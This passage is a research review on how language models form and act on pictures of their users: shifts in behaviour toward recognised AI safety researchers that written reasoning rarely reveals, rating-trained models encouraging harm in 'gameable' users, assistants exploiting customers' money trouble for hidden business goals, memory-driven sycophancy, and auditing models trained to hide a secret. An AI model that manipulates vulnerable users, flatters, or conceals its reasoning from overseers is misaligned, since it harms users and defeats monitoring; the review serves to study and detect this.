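None of these studies measured the model's internal estimate of the user's expertise. Reusens and colleagues came closest by changing the label while keeping the user's words the same. But their instruction told the model how to respond, so the results don't show what the model would infer by itself. They also asked the models to guess, before answering, whether the writer was a native speaker. Three of the five models then did 1 to 3 points better for native speakers, but the extra question lowered accuracy for both groups.

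Work on activations has the opposite gap, since neither of two relevant studies measured whether factual accuracy changed. Okamoto and Sarti decoded expertise from a model's activations, and the Harvard group steered Llama-2-Chat to treat users as having little schooling. The false claim about flights to Hawaii is a single example, and it concerns social class rather than expertise.

Researchers have tested this link for gender. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) identified activations in three open models that encode a patient's gender. Changing these activations altered the models' clinical predictions, such as the patient's risk of depression.

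Researchers could run a similar experiment for expertise by steering a model towards "expert" while it answers novices' factual questions, and counting correct, wrong and refused answers separately. If this steering reduced errors and random steering did not, the model's low estimate of the user's expertise would probably have caused some of the errors. If the steering changed only the vocabulary and length of the answers, the estimate would affect how the model explains things but not whether it gets them right.

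## Do models treat people they recognise differently?

The biographies and labels in the tests of answer quality described kinds of people, such as a villager with little schooling or a non-native speaker. Sometimes a model has a more specific clue, such as the name of someone whose papers and interviews were in its training data. In *User awareness in frontier models* (Transluce, August 2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested whether recognising someone changes how a model behaves. They use "user awareness" to mean a model's ability to work out who it is dealing with from clues in its input, and to act on that.

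### How a coding assistant learns who its user is

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, gives the model much more text than the user types. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the assistant can read the user's project files and recent changes. At the start of each session it also loads up to 200 lines of a memory file, where Claude saves things like the user's preferences.

Zhong and colleagues found that version 2.1.197 also added the e-mail address of the user's Anthropic account, if the user had logged in to one. Aident AI's *Claude Code Using Your Personal Email?* describes a July 2026 bug report about the same behaviour in version 2.1.220. Someone who types only "fix the failing tests" may therefore have revealed their full name and employer through that address. Models can name some authors from their writing alone, as Desai and colleagues showed, but an e-mail address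 makes identification much easier.

The researchers checked that the model could connect such clues with information about the person. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a user's name, address and occupation, and asked it about that user. Its answers included specific achievements for 61% to 71% of famous users, though they sometimes expressed uncertainty about whether this was the same person. The answers were less certain when the model had only the address.

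### Separating the name from the employer

The researchers created 280 user identities in four groups of 70. The table gives an example from each group. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation.

| Group | Example | Background in memory file | E-mail address |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | Kyle Joffrion (invented) | Student | Gmail |
| Unknown AI | Kyle Joffrion (invented) | MIRI | MIRI |
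| Famous AI | Eliezer Yudkowsky | MIRI | MIRI |
| Famous outside AI | Christian Klien | Racing driver | Gmail |

Comparing Joffrion the student with Joffrion at MIRI shows the effect of the employer, because the name stays the same. Comparing Joffrion at MIRI with Yudkowsky shows the effect of a name the model recognises. The actors, athletes and musicians in the last group show whether fame alone has an effect.

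This last comparison is the weakest. A racing driver's Gmail address is poor evidence that the user is the famous driver, whereas an address at an AI company supports the claim that the user works there. The researchers also rated 27 of the celebrities as hard for a model to recognise.

### Four tasks that have nothing to do with the user

Each identity got the same 100 or so items in each task, and the model answered each item once.

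- In the dilemmas, the model said whether it would take an action, such as giving a food voucher to a starving person who wasn't on the approved list. It then gave its confidence that it would really act that way.
- For questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, the model estimated its chance of answering correctly without trying to.
- In the grading task, the model scored an assistant's reply from 1 to 10. The reply appeared either as a quotation or as the model's own previous turn.
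- The borderline requests sounded harmful but might be innocent. Another model, which didn't know who the user was, judged whether the response refused, gave real help or showed suspicion of the user.

For each identity, the researchers calculated a shift:

shift = average result for this user − average result for the general population on the same items

The table shows the average shifts for famous people in AI. A shift of zero means the model treated the user like an ordinary person. The grading results come from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the others from Claude Sonnet 5.

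| Measure | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Confidence that it would act as it said | −1.4 points |
| Estimated chance of solving a hard question | −1.5 points |
| Grade for a quoted reply, out of 10 | −0.11 |
| How often it reasoned before stating its confidence | +4.0 points |
| How often it reasoned about borderline requests | +10 points |

Confidence, estimated ability and grades shifted in the same direction for invented people at the same employers, but by less. The employer therefore accounts for part of the effect, and the known name adds to it.

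### A few people with large effects

The results varied widely between people, which the averages don't show. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's confidence in the dilemmas fell by 5.0 points and the rate at which it reasoned rose by 25 points. Each figure for a named person averages the results for two addresses, one at their employer and one they had published.

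The average confidence for ordinary users varies partly because the model's answers are random (a standard deviation of 0.45 points) and partly because of stable differences between users (0.44 points). Together these give:

√(0.45² + 0.44²) ≈ 0.63 points

Askell's shift is nearly eight times as large, so chance can't explain it. The results for suspicion are noisier. Claude's responses to Askell's borderline requests showed suspicion 7.3 points less often, but a shift of about 2.5 standard deviations is less remarkable among 280 identities. For the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of language models, suspicion rose by 14 points, or almost five standard deviations.

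The researchers also ranked all 280 identities by the average size of their shifts across five measures, ignoring direction. Only 23 were safety researchers, but they took the top five places and eight of the top ten. Askell and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had the largest overall shifts. Zhong and colleagues stress that the results describe how models respond to a name, and they found no evidence that anyone had sought special treatment.

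Claude refused requests from famous people in AI about as often as requests from other people. Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024) found in *Who's asking? User personas and the mechanics of latent misalignment* that a model's estimate of a user's intent affects whether it refuses, and Holmov and colleagues confirmed this in newer models.

### Other models

The researchers repeated the dilemmas and the grading task on 24 models from six families (DeepSeek, GLM, GPT, Gemini Flash, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet). They compared Askell with two invented people, each with an Anthropic address in one version and a Gmail address in the other. The table shows how she compares with the Gmail users, after correcting for testing many models.

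| Measure | Models with a lower result for Askell | Significantly lower |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in dilemmas | 22 of 24 | 16 |
| Grade for a quoted reply | 21 of 24 | 13 |
| Grade for the model's own previous turn | 22 of 24 | 12 |

No model had a significant shift in the opposite direction, and shifts were not consistently larger or smaller in newer versions. The researchers chose Askell because her effect on Claude was among the largest, so the Claude results don't represent how it responds to other people. This is less of a problem for the other model families, since the researchers didn't choose her for her effect on them.

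The choice of person also affected GLM-5.2, a Chinese model tested with all 280 identities. Its confidence on the dilemmas again fell for famous AI people, by 1.4 points with employer addresses and 1.6 with published ones. Safety researchers again took eight of the top ten places for overall shift, but Yudkowsky ranked first and Askell 45th. Differences in suspicion between individuals were no longer significant. The comparison with Claude isn't exact, because GLM-5.2 received the identity in a short system prompt instead of through Claude Code.

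The second-largest shift on GLM-5.2 came from an invented person, "Angel Diaz", with an address at the safety organisation Redwood Research. The model had no famous person to recognise, so the employer may have caused the shift, or this combination of name and employer may have scored high by chance. A large shift for one identity doesn't always mean that the model knows anything about that person.

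The pattern was similar when Claude had only the user's e-mail address and no description of them. On GLM-5.2, the average fall in confidence was then 0.8 points for employer addresses and 0.65 for published ones, about half the fall with the full identity.

### Effects that the reasoning doesn't mention

If a model's reasoning included a remark like "this user works on AI safety, so I should be careful", people could detect the effect by reading it. Zhong and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to search for such remarks in 14,066 trials from the main experiment, concentrating on identities with especially high or low shifts. Remarks about who the user was appeared in 0.84% of trials, and remarks that the exchange might be a test appeared in 1.5%.

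These remarks are too rare to explain the largest shift. At most 7 of the 100 transcripts for any identity and task contained either kind of remark. The researchers scored confidence by replacing any answer *x* below 50% with 100 − *x*, so the score always lies between 50 and 100. Even if the score fell by the full 50 points in all seven transcripts, the average would fall by only 3.5 points, less than the 5.0-point shift for Askell.

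For Claude Sonnet, however, the researchers could see only summaries of the reasoning, which may leave out remarks about the user. Turning reasoning off avoids this problem. Without reasoning, confidence fell by an average of 1.07 or 1.26 points for famous AI people, depending on the address, compared with 1.34 and 1.52 with reasoning. The shift for Askell stayed at about 5 points. Most of the effect therefore doesn't depend on written reasoning.

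Stating a person's job works differently. The researchers described 32 invented employees of leading AI companies as people who test models for misaligned behaviour. These descriptions lowered Claude's confidence by 3.8 points on average, but only by 1.7 when reasoning was off. For some of these employees, Claude mentioned a possible test in its reasoning in 48% of responses and the user's identity in 25%.

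Where a clue appears can also affect whether a model mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) reports that models more often acknowledge a preference in their reasoning when it comes from the user's message than when a tool returns it. A model might likewise be less likely to mention an address that software added. But Claude often mentioned the job descriptions, which were also in the background information, so position can't be the whole explanation.

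Newer models mention the user's identity less in their reasoning. In the runs with Askell's identity, GLM-4.6 referred to it in 64% of its reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The rate was below 3% for the latest GPT and Claude models in the study, although some, including Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, still had significant shifts. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the exception among recent models, at 63%.

Part of the decline in commercial models could come from changes in how companies summarise reasoning. Rates also fell for GLM and DeepSeek, where this is less likely because researchers can usually read their reasoning in full. An overseer who relies on written reasoning would miss most of these effects in the latest GPT and Claude models.

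### Small effects and invented users

An average fall of 1.4 points in stated confidence, for example from 80% to 78.6%, is easy to miss. The 1.5-point shift in estimated ability is even harder to see, because one user's average over 100 questions varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, nearly as large as the shift itself. The study could detect this shift only by averaging over many people.

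The shifts are consistent, but they mostly change the level of the answers rather than their order. Dilemmas that produced high confidence for ordinary users generally did so for famous ones too. Relative position changed significantly for 13 of 100 dilemmas, 28 of 100 quoted replies and only one borderline request. So someone who asks a model to rank several replies would usually get a similar ranking whoever they were, even if the grades were lower.

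The effect also depends on the task. Zhong and colleagues ran a small pilot and kept the tasks and Claude models that showed clear effects, so the average shifts aren't estimates for everything a model does. They dropped several other tasks, including one in which the model judged whether an AI had cheated on its task. Stricter grading instructions sometimes removed the gap. Three of four detailed scoring guides written by other models did so, but the longest one didn't.

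The famous names are also not a fair sample of the people whom models recognise, because the researchers picked them by hand and deliberately included many safety researchers. A better sample could draw on a measure such as NameRank, which *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) uses to compare how well 36 models recognise 4,685 people, projects and other entities. Researchers could then compare safety researchers with other people whom a model recognises equally well.

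Even so, the results give reason to doubt safety tests that use only invented people and companies. A model might behave well towards an invented user but differently towards a real official or executive, and such a test would miss the difference. The study found no serious misbehaviour of this kind, but it mostly measured statements of confidence, grades and single replies, rather than behaviour in long tasks where a model could do real damage.

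Safety researchers who test Claude Code while logged in to their own accounts may see a more hesitant model than most users do. They could reduce this risk by running the same tasks under several identities, including real people, invented colleagues of those people, and ordinary users.

### What causes the difference

The experiments changed the model's input and measured its output, so they don't show what happens inside the model. Zhong and colleagues think it very unlikely that companies trained models to treat particular researchers differently, but they don't know how the behaviour arose.

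A model may recognise a safety researcher and treat the exchange as a test without writing this down. Researchers disagree about whether a model's suspicion of being tested matters even when the model does write it down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one study that found these written suspicions had little effect on open models' benchmark results, and another that found they made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often.

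A model's activations could reveal that it suspects a test even when its reasoning doesn't mention this. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) describes Anthropic's use of internal readouts to study its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the test transcripts, the readouts linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, but cheema points out that Anthropic did not report how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Comparing similar readouts for Askell and her invented colleagues could show whether her name makes the model more likely to suspect a test.

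The model's confidence could also fall without it forming any picture of the user. Askell's name may often appear in training text near discussions of what Claude is like and how uncertain its self-knowledge is, so the name could make cautious language more likely wherever it appears. To test this, researchers could name Askell in the memory file as a colleague of an ordinary user. If confidence fell just as much, the model would be responding to the name rather than to who was asking.

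Since GLM-5.2's parameters are public, researchers could also copy its activations at Yudkowsky's name into a run that names an unknown MIRI employee, and see at which layers this lowers the model's confidence. If copying only what the model had computed about his profession had the same effect, the model would be treating him as a member of a group. If the effect required information specific to Yudkowsky, that would be evidence that the model uses a representation of him as an individual. A probe that detects his name would prove little, because the name is in the prompt.

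## Can a model use its picture of the user to manipulate them?

Weaver (2025), in *Inside the Black Box*, quotes an example from the law professor Jonathan Zittrain. A car dealer's chatbot helps someone choose a car, and by the end of the conversation it may have a good estimate of how much they are willing to spend. It could use that estimate to suggest cars they can afford, or to push the price up to their limit. Choi and colleagues offer the rule of thumb that tailoring is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it.

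Four things have to be true for a model to use its picture of a user to manipulate them. The model has to infer something that makes the user easier to influence. Training, or the business that runs the chatbot, has to reward the model for exploiting that weakness. The model has to tailor its answer to the weakness, and the user has to be unable to see that it has done so.

Researchers have good evidence that models can infer personal traits from text. They have also gotten models to exploit users in experiments, through training or instructions, but in most of these experiments the users were invented and the prompt described their weakness. The evidence that personal information helps a chatbot influence real people is weaker. Almost no study has traced manipulation to a representation of the user measured in a model's activations.

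### Training on users' ratings

Companies can train a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model might learn from this. In each round, Llama-3-8B-Instruct talked to users played by other language models, and the researchers trained it towards the responses with the highest ratings and away from those with the lowest.

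In the first experiments, all the simulated users rated some kind of bad behaviour highly. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging people who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and telling users that failed bookings had gone through.

In a more realistic version of the therapy conversations, only some users, whom the researchers call "gameable", rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the rest appropriate advice.

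An invented example shows why training can favour manipulating only the users who reward it. Suppose 2% of users are gameable and rate honest advice 0.5 and harmful encouragement 1, while other users rate the same responses 0.8 and 0. Giving everyone honest advice earns an average rating of 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.794. Giving the gameable users harmful encouragement and everyone else honest advice earns 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.804, the highest average possible.

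The gain depends on telling the users apart. If *p* is the probability that a user is gameable, harmful encouragement earns more than honest advice only when

p > 0.5p + 0.8(1 − p)

This requires odds of at least 1.6 to 1 that the user is gameable. The odds start at 2 to 98, so the model needs a cue that is about 78 times as common among gameable users as among others.

The experiment gave the model strong cues about its users. Each conversation began with a description of the user, written like a chatbot's memory, and one gameable user's description said that he tended to follow suggestions without questioning them. Williams and colleagues report that the model still targeted gameable users when it wasn't told they were gullible. Even so, the cues in real conversations may be much weaker.

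Adding safety examples did little to prevent the behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the problem, because the model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original.

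The simulated ratings don't show how often real people reward such behaviour. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human ratings. People preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. When the user had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the margin was 23.4 points in one collection and −2.3 in another. Real ratings can therefore reward telling people what they want to hear, but whether they do depends heavily on who gives the ratings and how the researchers collect them.

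Real users may not divide neatly into gameable and non-gameable either. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports that people's susceptibility varied with a message's wording and context, and suggests that it may not be a fixed trait.

### Hidden instructions from a business

A model can also exploit a user's weakness to meet a goal set by the business that deploys it. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as customer service assistants in 540 invented situations, each with two options. They first found out which option a model recommended on its own, then told it in the system prompt, which customers don't see, to get the customer to choose the other one.

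In one case, a customer said that money was extremely tight and asked whether to take a $150 travel voucher or a $420 refund. Without a goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When told to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

The researchers paired each message with a control that stated the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." They measured the share of replies, *e*, that used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to accept the goal. The targeting effect is

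τ = (e_goal − e_no goal) for the weakness − (e_goal − e_no goal) for the control

If the goal raised this share by 18 points for customers short of money and by 8 points for those with plenty, τ would be 10 points. The table shows the results for the nine open models.

| Instruction | Replies that pushed the goal | Targeting of distress | Targeting of money trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal | 13.9% | n/a | n/a |
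| Goal | 54.1% | +6.7 points | +10.4 points |
| Goal, with points for success | 69.3% | +11.6 points | +15.8 points |
| Goal that the assistant must hide | 26.2% | +0.4 points | +10.2 points |

The version with points also told the assistant to reason about what the customer believes, wants and fears. This instruction is close to asking for a user model, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the points.

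Of the 15 models, 14 pushed the goal and 12 exploited distress or money trouble. The effects reached 19.4 and 21.6 points for the newest Gemini model tested. GPT-6.1 Sol almost never pushed the goal, and GPT-5.4-mini used money trouble less than its control, so exploitation is not inevitable. The open models also didn't exploit every weakness. They put less pressure on customers who said they didn't understand the subject than on those who said they did.

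Customers would have trouble noticing any of this. Two people read 50 replies that pushed an option, all from an assistant that had to hide its goal, and judged whether a business goal was behind each one. One person was right 56% of the time and the other 66%, while guessing would give about 50%.

Jiang and colleagues measured only what the models wrote, not its effect on people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) found, in experiments in the US, Britain and India, that how often a model tries to manipulate people doesn't reliably predict how well it succeeds. But Jiang and colleagues describe an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advisers with a hidden objective raised the odds of people choosing the worse option five- to eightfold. The participants still rated the advisers as helpful.

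### Does personal information make persuasion more effective?

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a social or political question with either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The table shows how much each condition changed the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate, compared with debating a person who didn't have this information.

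| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal information | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without it | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Person with personal information | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 with the information to people without it, so it combines the effect of the information with the effect of debating GPT-4 instead of a person. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the information isolates the effect of the information. The odds were about 49% higher with it (1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49).

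The original article reported this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04). In an *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi and colleagues changed the P value to 0.07, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. They now write that this comparison alone can't establish that personalization gave GPT-4 an advantage.

A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found a small benefit from personalization. Its three experiments covered 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and their reasons for it. Others had been trained on such information together with nine demographic and political details.

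On average, personalization moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points, and no personalization method added more than 1 point. By comparison, a basic instruction to persuade moved opinions by about 8.3 points, and telling the model to provide facts and evidence added another 2.29. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

These results are compatible, because the corrected interval in the debate study ranges from no effect to more than doubled odds. The larger study makes a small effect more likely, at least for political opinions and the kind of information people give in a survey. Neither study tested whether a model could find and exploit a personal weakness over many conversations.

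A chatbot that misjudges its user could become less persuasive. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalized appeals for donations raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals written for a different kind of person than the recipient consistently did worse than generic ones.

Most persuasion experiments pay people to discuss a chosen topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, one version argued against the user's opinion of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

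One reason for the difference is that 40% of the users in the covert condition never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, the average effect on them would be 0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057, still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The chatbot's arguments were also brief, since it had to mention the subject in passing.

The experiment didn't compare personalized with generic arguments, but it gives a reason to think covert political persuasion is difficult even for a chatbot that people use every week. A sales assistant wouldn't face the same problem, because customers bring up the purchase themselves.

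### Memory, advertising and stored profiles

Chatbots can collect far more information about users than these persuasion trials gave them. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, note that Google's Gemini can use a person's web search history and that the Meta AI app uses activity on Facebook and Instagram. A personal agent that reads a user's e-mail and manages their accounts could learn about debts, illnesses or a recent divorce that the user never mentioned in a chat.

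Advertising gives businesses a reason to use information about users. The survey *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes an experiment in which chatbots drew out personal details from users and then worked sponsored content into their messages. With GPT-4o, 13% more participants said the chatbot had influenced them when it included adverts than when it did not.

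Most research on stored profiles has measured whether they make models agree with users too readily. Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and used them as context when asking models for personal advice. Adding a memory profile that summarized what the conversations revealed about the user raised excessive agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. Some models also became more agreeable after artificial conversations that contained nothing about the user, so part of the increase may come from having any earlier conversation.

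For political explanations, the researchers asked participants whether each model had inferred their views correctly. The explanations reflected participants' views more closely only when the model had inferred those views correctly. This is some evidence that a model's picture of its user affects what it tells them, although people whose views are easy to infer may also discuss different things from other people.

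Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how a profile of the user affects a model's answers. They used 3,298 messages from invented users, and most of the messages called for some disagreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase. But the researchers wrote each message to fit a particular user, so the matching profile could also have made that user's claim seem more plausible.

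How software stores memories matters too. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked models a related question. They gave the models either the full conversation or notes a commercial memory system had extracted from it. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched from a correct answer to the one that fitted the user's mistake.

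| Context | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

Bensal and colleagues mainly blame the extraction, which kept short notes on what the user believed but dropped the context that corrected those beliefs. In a version where the user accepted a correction, the rate for Mem0 on moral questions across models fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. One misleading note can therefore make a model more sycophantic without giving it a more detailed picture of the person. *PersistBench* (2026) also found that switching off stored memories substantially reduced sycophancy.

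### Rules on profiling and exploitation

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system has the purpose or effect of distorting the person's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

The customer who is short of money would probably count as vulnerable under this rule, but losing $270 by taking the voucher may not count as significant harm. Ordinary anxiety about a decision isn't on the list of vulnerabilities. The Act also bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only where significant harm is involved.

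The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, covers profiling more broadly. It defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example their economic situation, health or interests. People can object to profiling for direct marketing, but it is hard to object to an inference they don't know about.

Neither law requires proof that a network contains a representation of the user. An authority could compare what a chatbot tells customers who differ in one respect, as Jiang and colleagues did. The researchers also suggest that platforms could require businesses to register the commercial goals they give their assistants.

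### Is an internal user model involved?

None of the studies of manipulation, persuasion or memory above measured the models' activations. A sales assistant that reads "Money is extremely tight" could repeat these words in its pitch without representing the customer as poor. The closest evidence is the Harvard group's single example of a steered model misleading a user about flights to Hawaii, but misleading the user didn't serve any goal the model had.

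Attaching the cue to someone else, as Viégas and Wattenberg did with expensive cars, would help separate the two explanations. If only the customer's sister were short of money and the assistant still used money trouble to sell the voucher, it would not be relying on an estimate of the customer's finances.

Researchers could test this more directly on the model that Williams and colleagues trained, since it is small and the code is public. They could train a probe to identify gameable users, check it against a text-only baseline, and then remove the probe's direction from the model's activations. If the model stopped encouraging harmful behaviour in gameable users but kept giving everyone else the same advice, it would be relying on an internal estimate of the user. Running the same probe on the original model would show whether training created this estimate or taught the model to use one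 it already had.

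## Can users and overseers make use of the model's picture of the user?

People can't correct a chatbot's estimate of them if they never see it. In 2023, Viégas and Wattenberg proposed a dashboard that would display the estimate next to the conversation. A year later, Chen and colleagues built one, called TalkTuner, and watched 19 people use it.

### The TalkTuner study

TalkTuner shows an ordinary chat with Llama-2-Chat on the right of the screen and a panel on the left. The panel lists the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, which all start as "unknown". As the conversation goes on, the panel shows the most likely category for each attribute, with a confidence from 0 to 100%. Users can set a category to 100% or 0%. TalkTuner then steers the model to match and replaces its answer with a new one.

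The participants were 11 women and 8 men, nearly all under 35. All had university degrees, nine had doctorates, and 16 were students or researchers. They asked for advice on a trip, an exercise plan and an outfit for a birthday party, using the chat alone for one task, the chat and panel for another, and the panel with its controls for the third.

Most participants liked the dashboard. On a seven-point scale, their average ratings were 6.11 for wanting to see the user model and 6.00 for wanting to use the controls. They were also significantly more willing to use the dashboard than the plain chat. But the group was small and highly educated, so these results can't show how the general public would react.

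Nearly half of the participants used the controls to find biased answers. One had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and when he set his class to "low", the new itinerary lasted only eight days. Three participants got fuller answers after setting their gender to male. Another participant, a woman who also got better answers that way, said she was sad that the setting didn't match her profile.

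These discoveries suggest what to test, but they don't show how the model treats real users. Participants compared a normal answer with a steered one, and steering can push activations beyond anything an ordinary conversation produces. Llama-2-Chat might never suggest a shorter trip to someone who merely mentions a tight budget. To find out, researchers would have to send it many itinerary requests that differ only in such cues.

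The panel also affected how much people trusted the chatbot. Ten participants linked their trust to whether the panel described them correctly. This could mislead them, since a model that infers someone's gender correctly can still give them bad travel advice. Seeing stereotyped answers often lowered participants' trust.

Five participants felt uncomfortable seeing what the chatbot had inferred about them, and six said the panel could be uncomfortable to look at, particularly when it was wrong. Correcting the panel can also be unpleasant, because a poor user would have to select "lower class". Seven participants worried about privacy, and three of them mentioned targeted advertising. Still, one participant said that if the user model was always there, she would rather see and adjust it than have it stay invisible.

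### What to display when the probe is unreliable

After six turns, the panel's accuracy averaged 78% across age, gender and education. If errors on the three attributes were independent, about 53% of users would see at least one mistake (1 − 0.78³ ≈ 0.53).

Chen and colleagues compare the panel to early fuel gauges, which swung wildly as the car moved but could still show drivers whether they had any fuel. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a driver can see the needle swing and allow for it, whereas a probe can give a steady, high-probability reading with no evidence behind it. In the forum experiment, one probe gave a neutral question a 94% probability of coming from a man.

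Starting the panel at "unknown" avoids this problem only until the first reading appears. One remedy is to compare each reading with the probe's output for neutral messages. If that output is 94% male, a reading of 95% male is almost no evidence about the user's gender, while a reading of 50% is strong evidence that the user is a woman. The panel could keep displaying "unknown" until the difference was large enough.

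A reading that is wrong about the user can also accurately show what the model assumes. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses while the panel displayed "female". Chen and colleagues saw responses match the displayed reading in this way several times. The mistaken reading was useful to him because it explained the bad advice and gave him something to change.

The display's wording should make clear that it describes the model's assumption about the user. "The chatbot is answering as if you were a woman" does this better than "Gender: female", which looks like a claim about the user. The percentages should also describe the model's assumptions. Across all the cases where the display shows 90% for a category, the model's answers should assume that category about 90% of the time. Developers could check this with the follow-up questions that Choi and colleagues used to measure revealed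 beliefs.

Users may not want the panel to remove every stereotype. The man who got dress suggestions would have welcomed conventional advice for men. Chen and colleagues conclude that a good design may let such users control bias instead of eliminating it automatically.

### Beliefs that could warn an overseer

Developers, auditors and automated monitors could use the same information to look for misbehaviour. A model's beliefs about its user may give it a reason to behave badly, and those beliefs may be readable even when its answer looks normal. The table gives three examples.

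| Belief about the user | What it might lead to | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| An expert with a firm opinion | Flattery | Remove the opinion and see whether the answer changes |
| A tester | Deliberate underperformance | Remove signs of a test and see whether the score rises |
| Someone who won't check the work | A false report of success | Compare the report with what the model did |

Flattery is the easiest to demonstrate. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), a user asked whether it is wrong not to tip when picking up food. When the question was neutral, the model answered "no" in 14 of 15 attempts. When the user added that they thought it was wrong, the model answered "yes" in 4 of 5. The answers often included no visible reasoning that would reveal the user's influence.

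A model's activations may reveal when it is flattering the user. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) cites earlier findings that a user's stated opinion can shift the model's preferred answer in its later layers. But it found that a different set of attention heads acts when the user only asks something like "Are you sure?" These heads suppress the model's original answer and promote a revised one. A monitor trained on stated opinions might therefore miss this second kind of flattery.

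Internal signals matter more as models do more without visible reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that many properties that help overseers catch misbehaviour are weakening. According to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the problems earlier models could solve this way.

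### A model trained to hide the user's gender

To test whether overseers can uncover a model's hidden belief, researchers need a model whose belief they already know. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, made one by fine-tuning Gemma 2 9B on 500 first-person questions with answers, on topics such as health and lifestyle. The answers always suited a user of one gender but never stated that gender. Further examples taught the model to deny knowing the user's gender when asked. They trained a "female" version and a "male" version.

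They also mixed in at least ten times as many unrelated chat examples. Without these, the fine-tuning had left the secret so prominent in the activations that it was unrealistically easy to read. The finished models used the secret. On new questions with two possible answers, one for each gender, they did about as well as the original model when it was told the gender.

A smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, acted as the auditor. It was told that the secret was the user's gender and had one guess, so it would be right half the time by chance. The table shows how well different methods helped it when the secret-keeping model was asked directly about the user's gender.

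| Method | What the auditor receives | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | The model's completion of a reply that starts with words like "My secret is" | Over 90% |
| User persona | A message the model writes in the user's role | Over 90% |
| Logit lens | Words that a middle layer's activations would predict | Better than the reply alone, but below prefilling |
| Sparse autoencoder | Active features, as descriptions or related words | Better than the reply alone, but below prefilling |
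| Noise or more random sampling | Replies from the disturbed model | Little improvement |

The user persona method assumes that the model learned to leave the secret out of the assistant's replies, but may not leave it out when it writes the user's words. The logit lens passes activations from a middle layer to the network's output step, skipping the later layers that might suppress the secret. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into a small number of features from a large learned dictionary.

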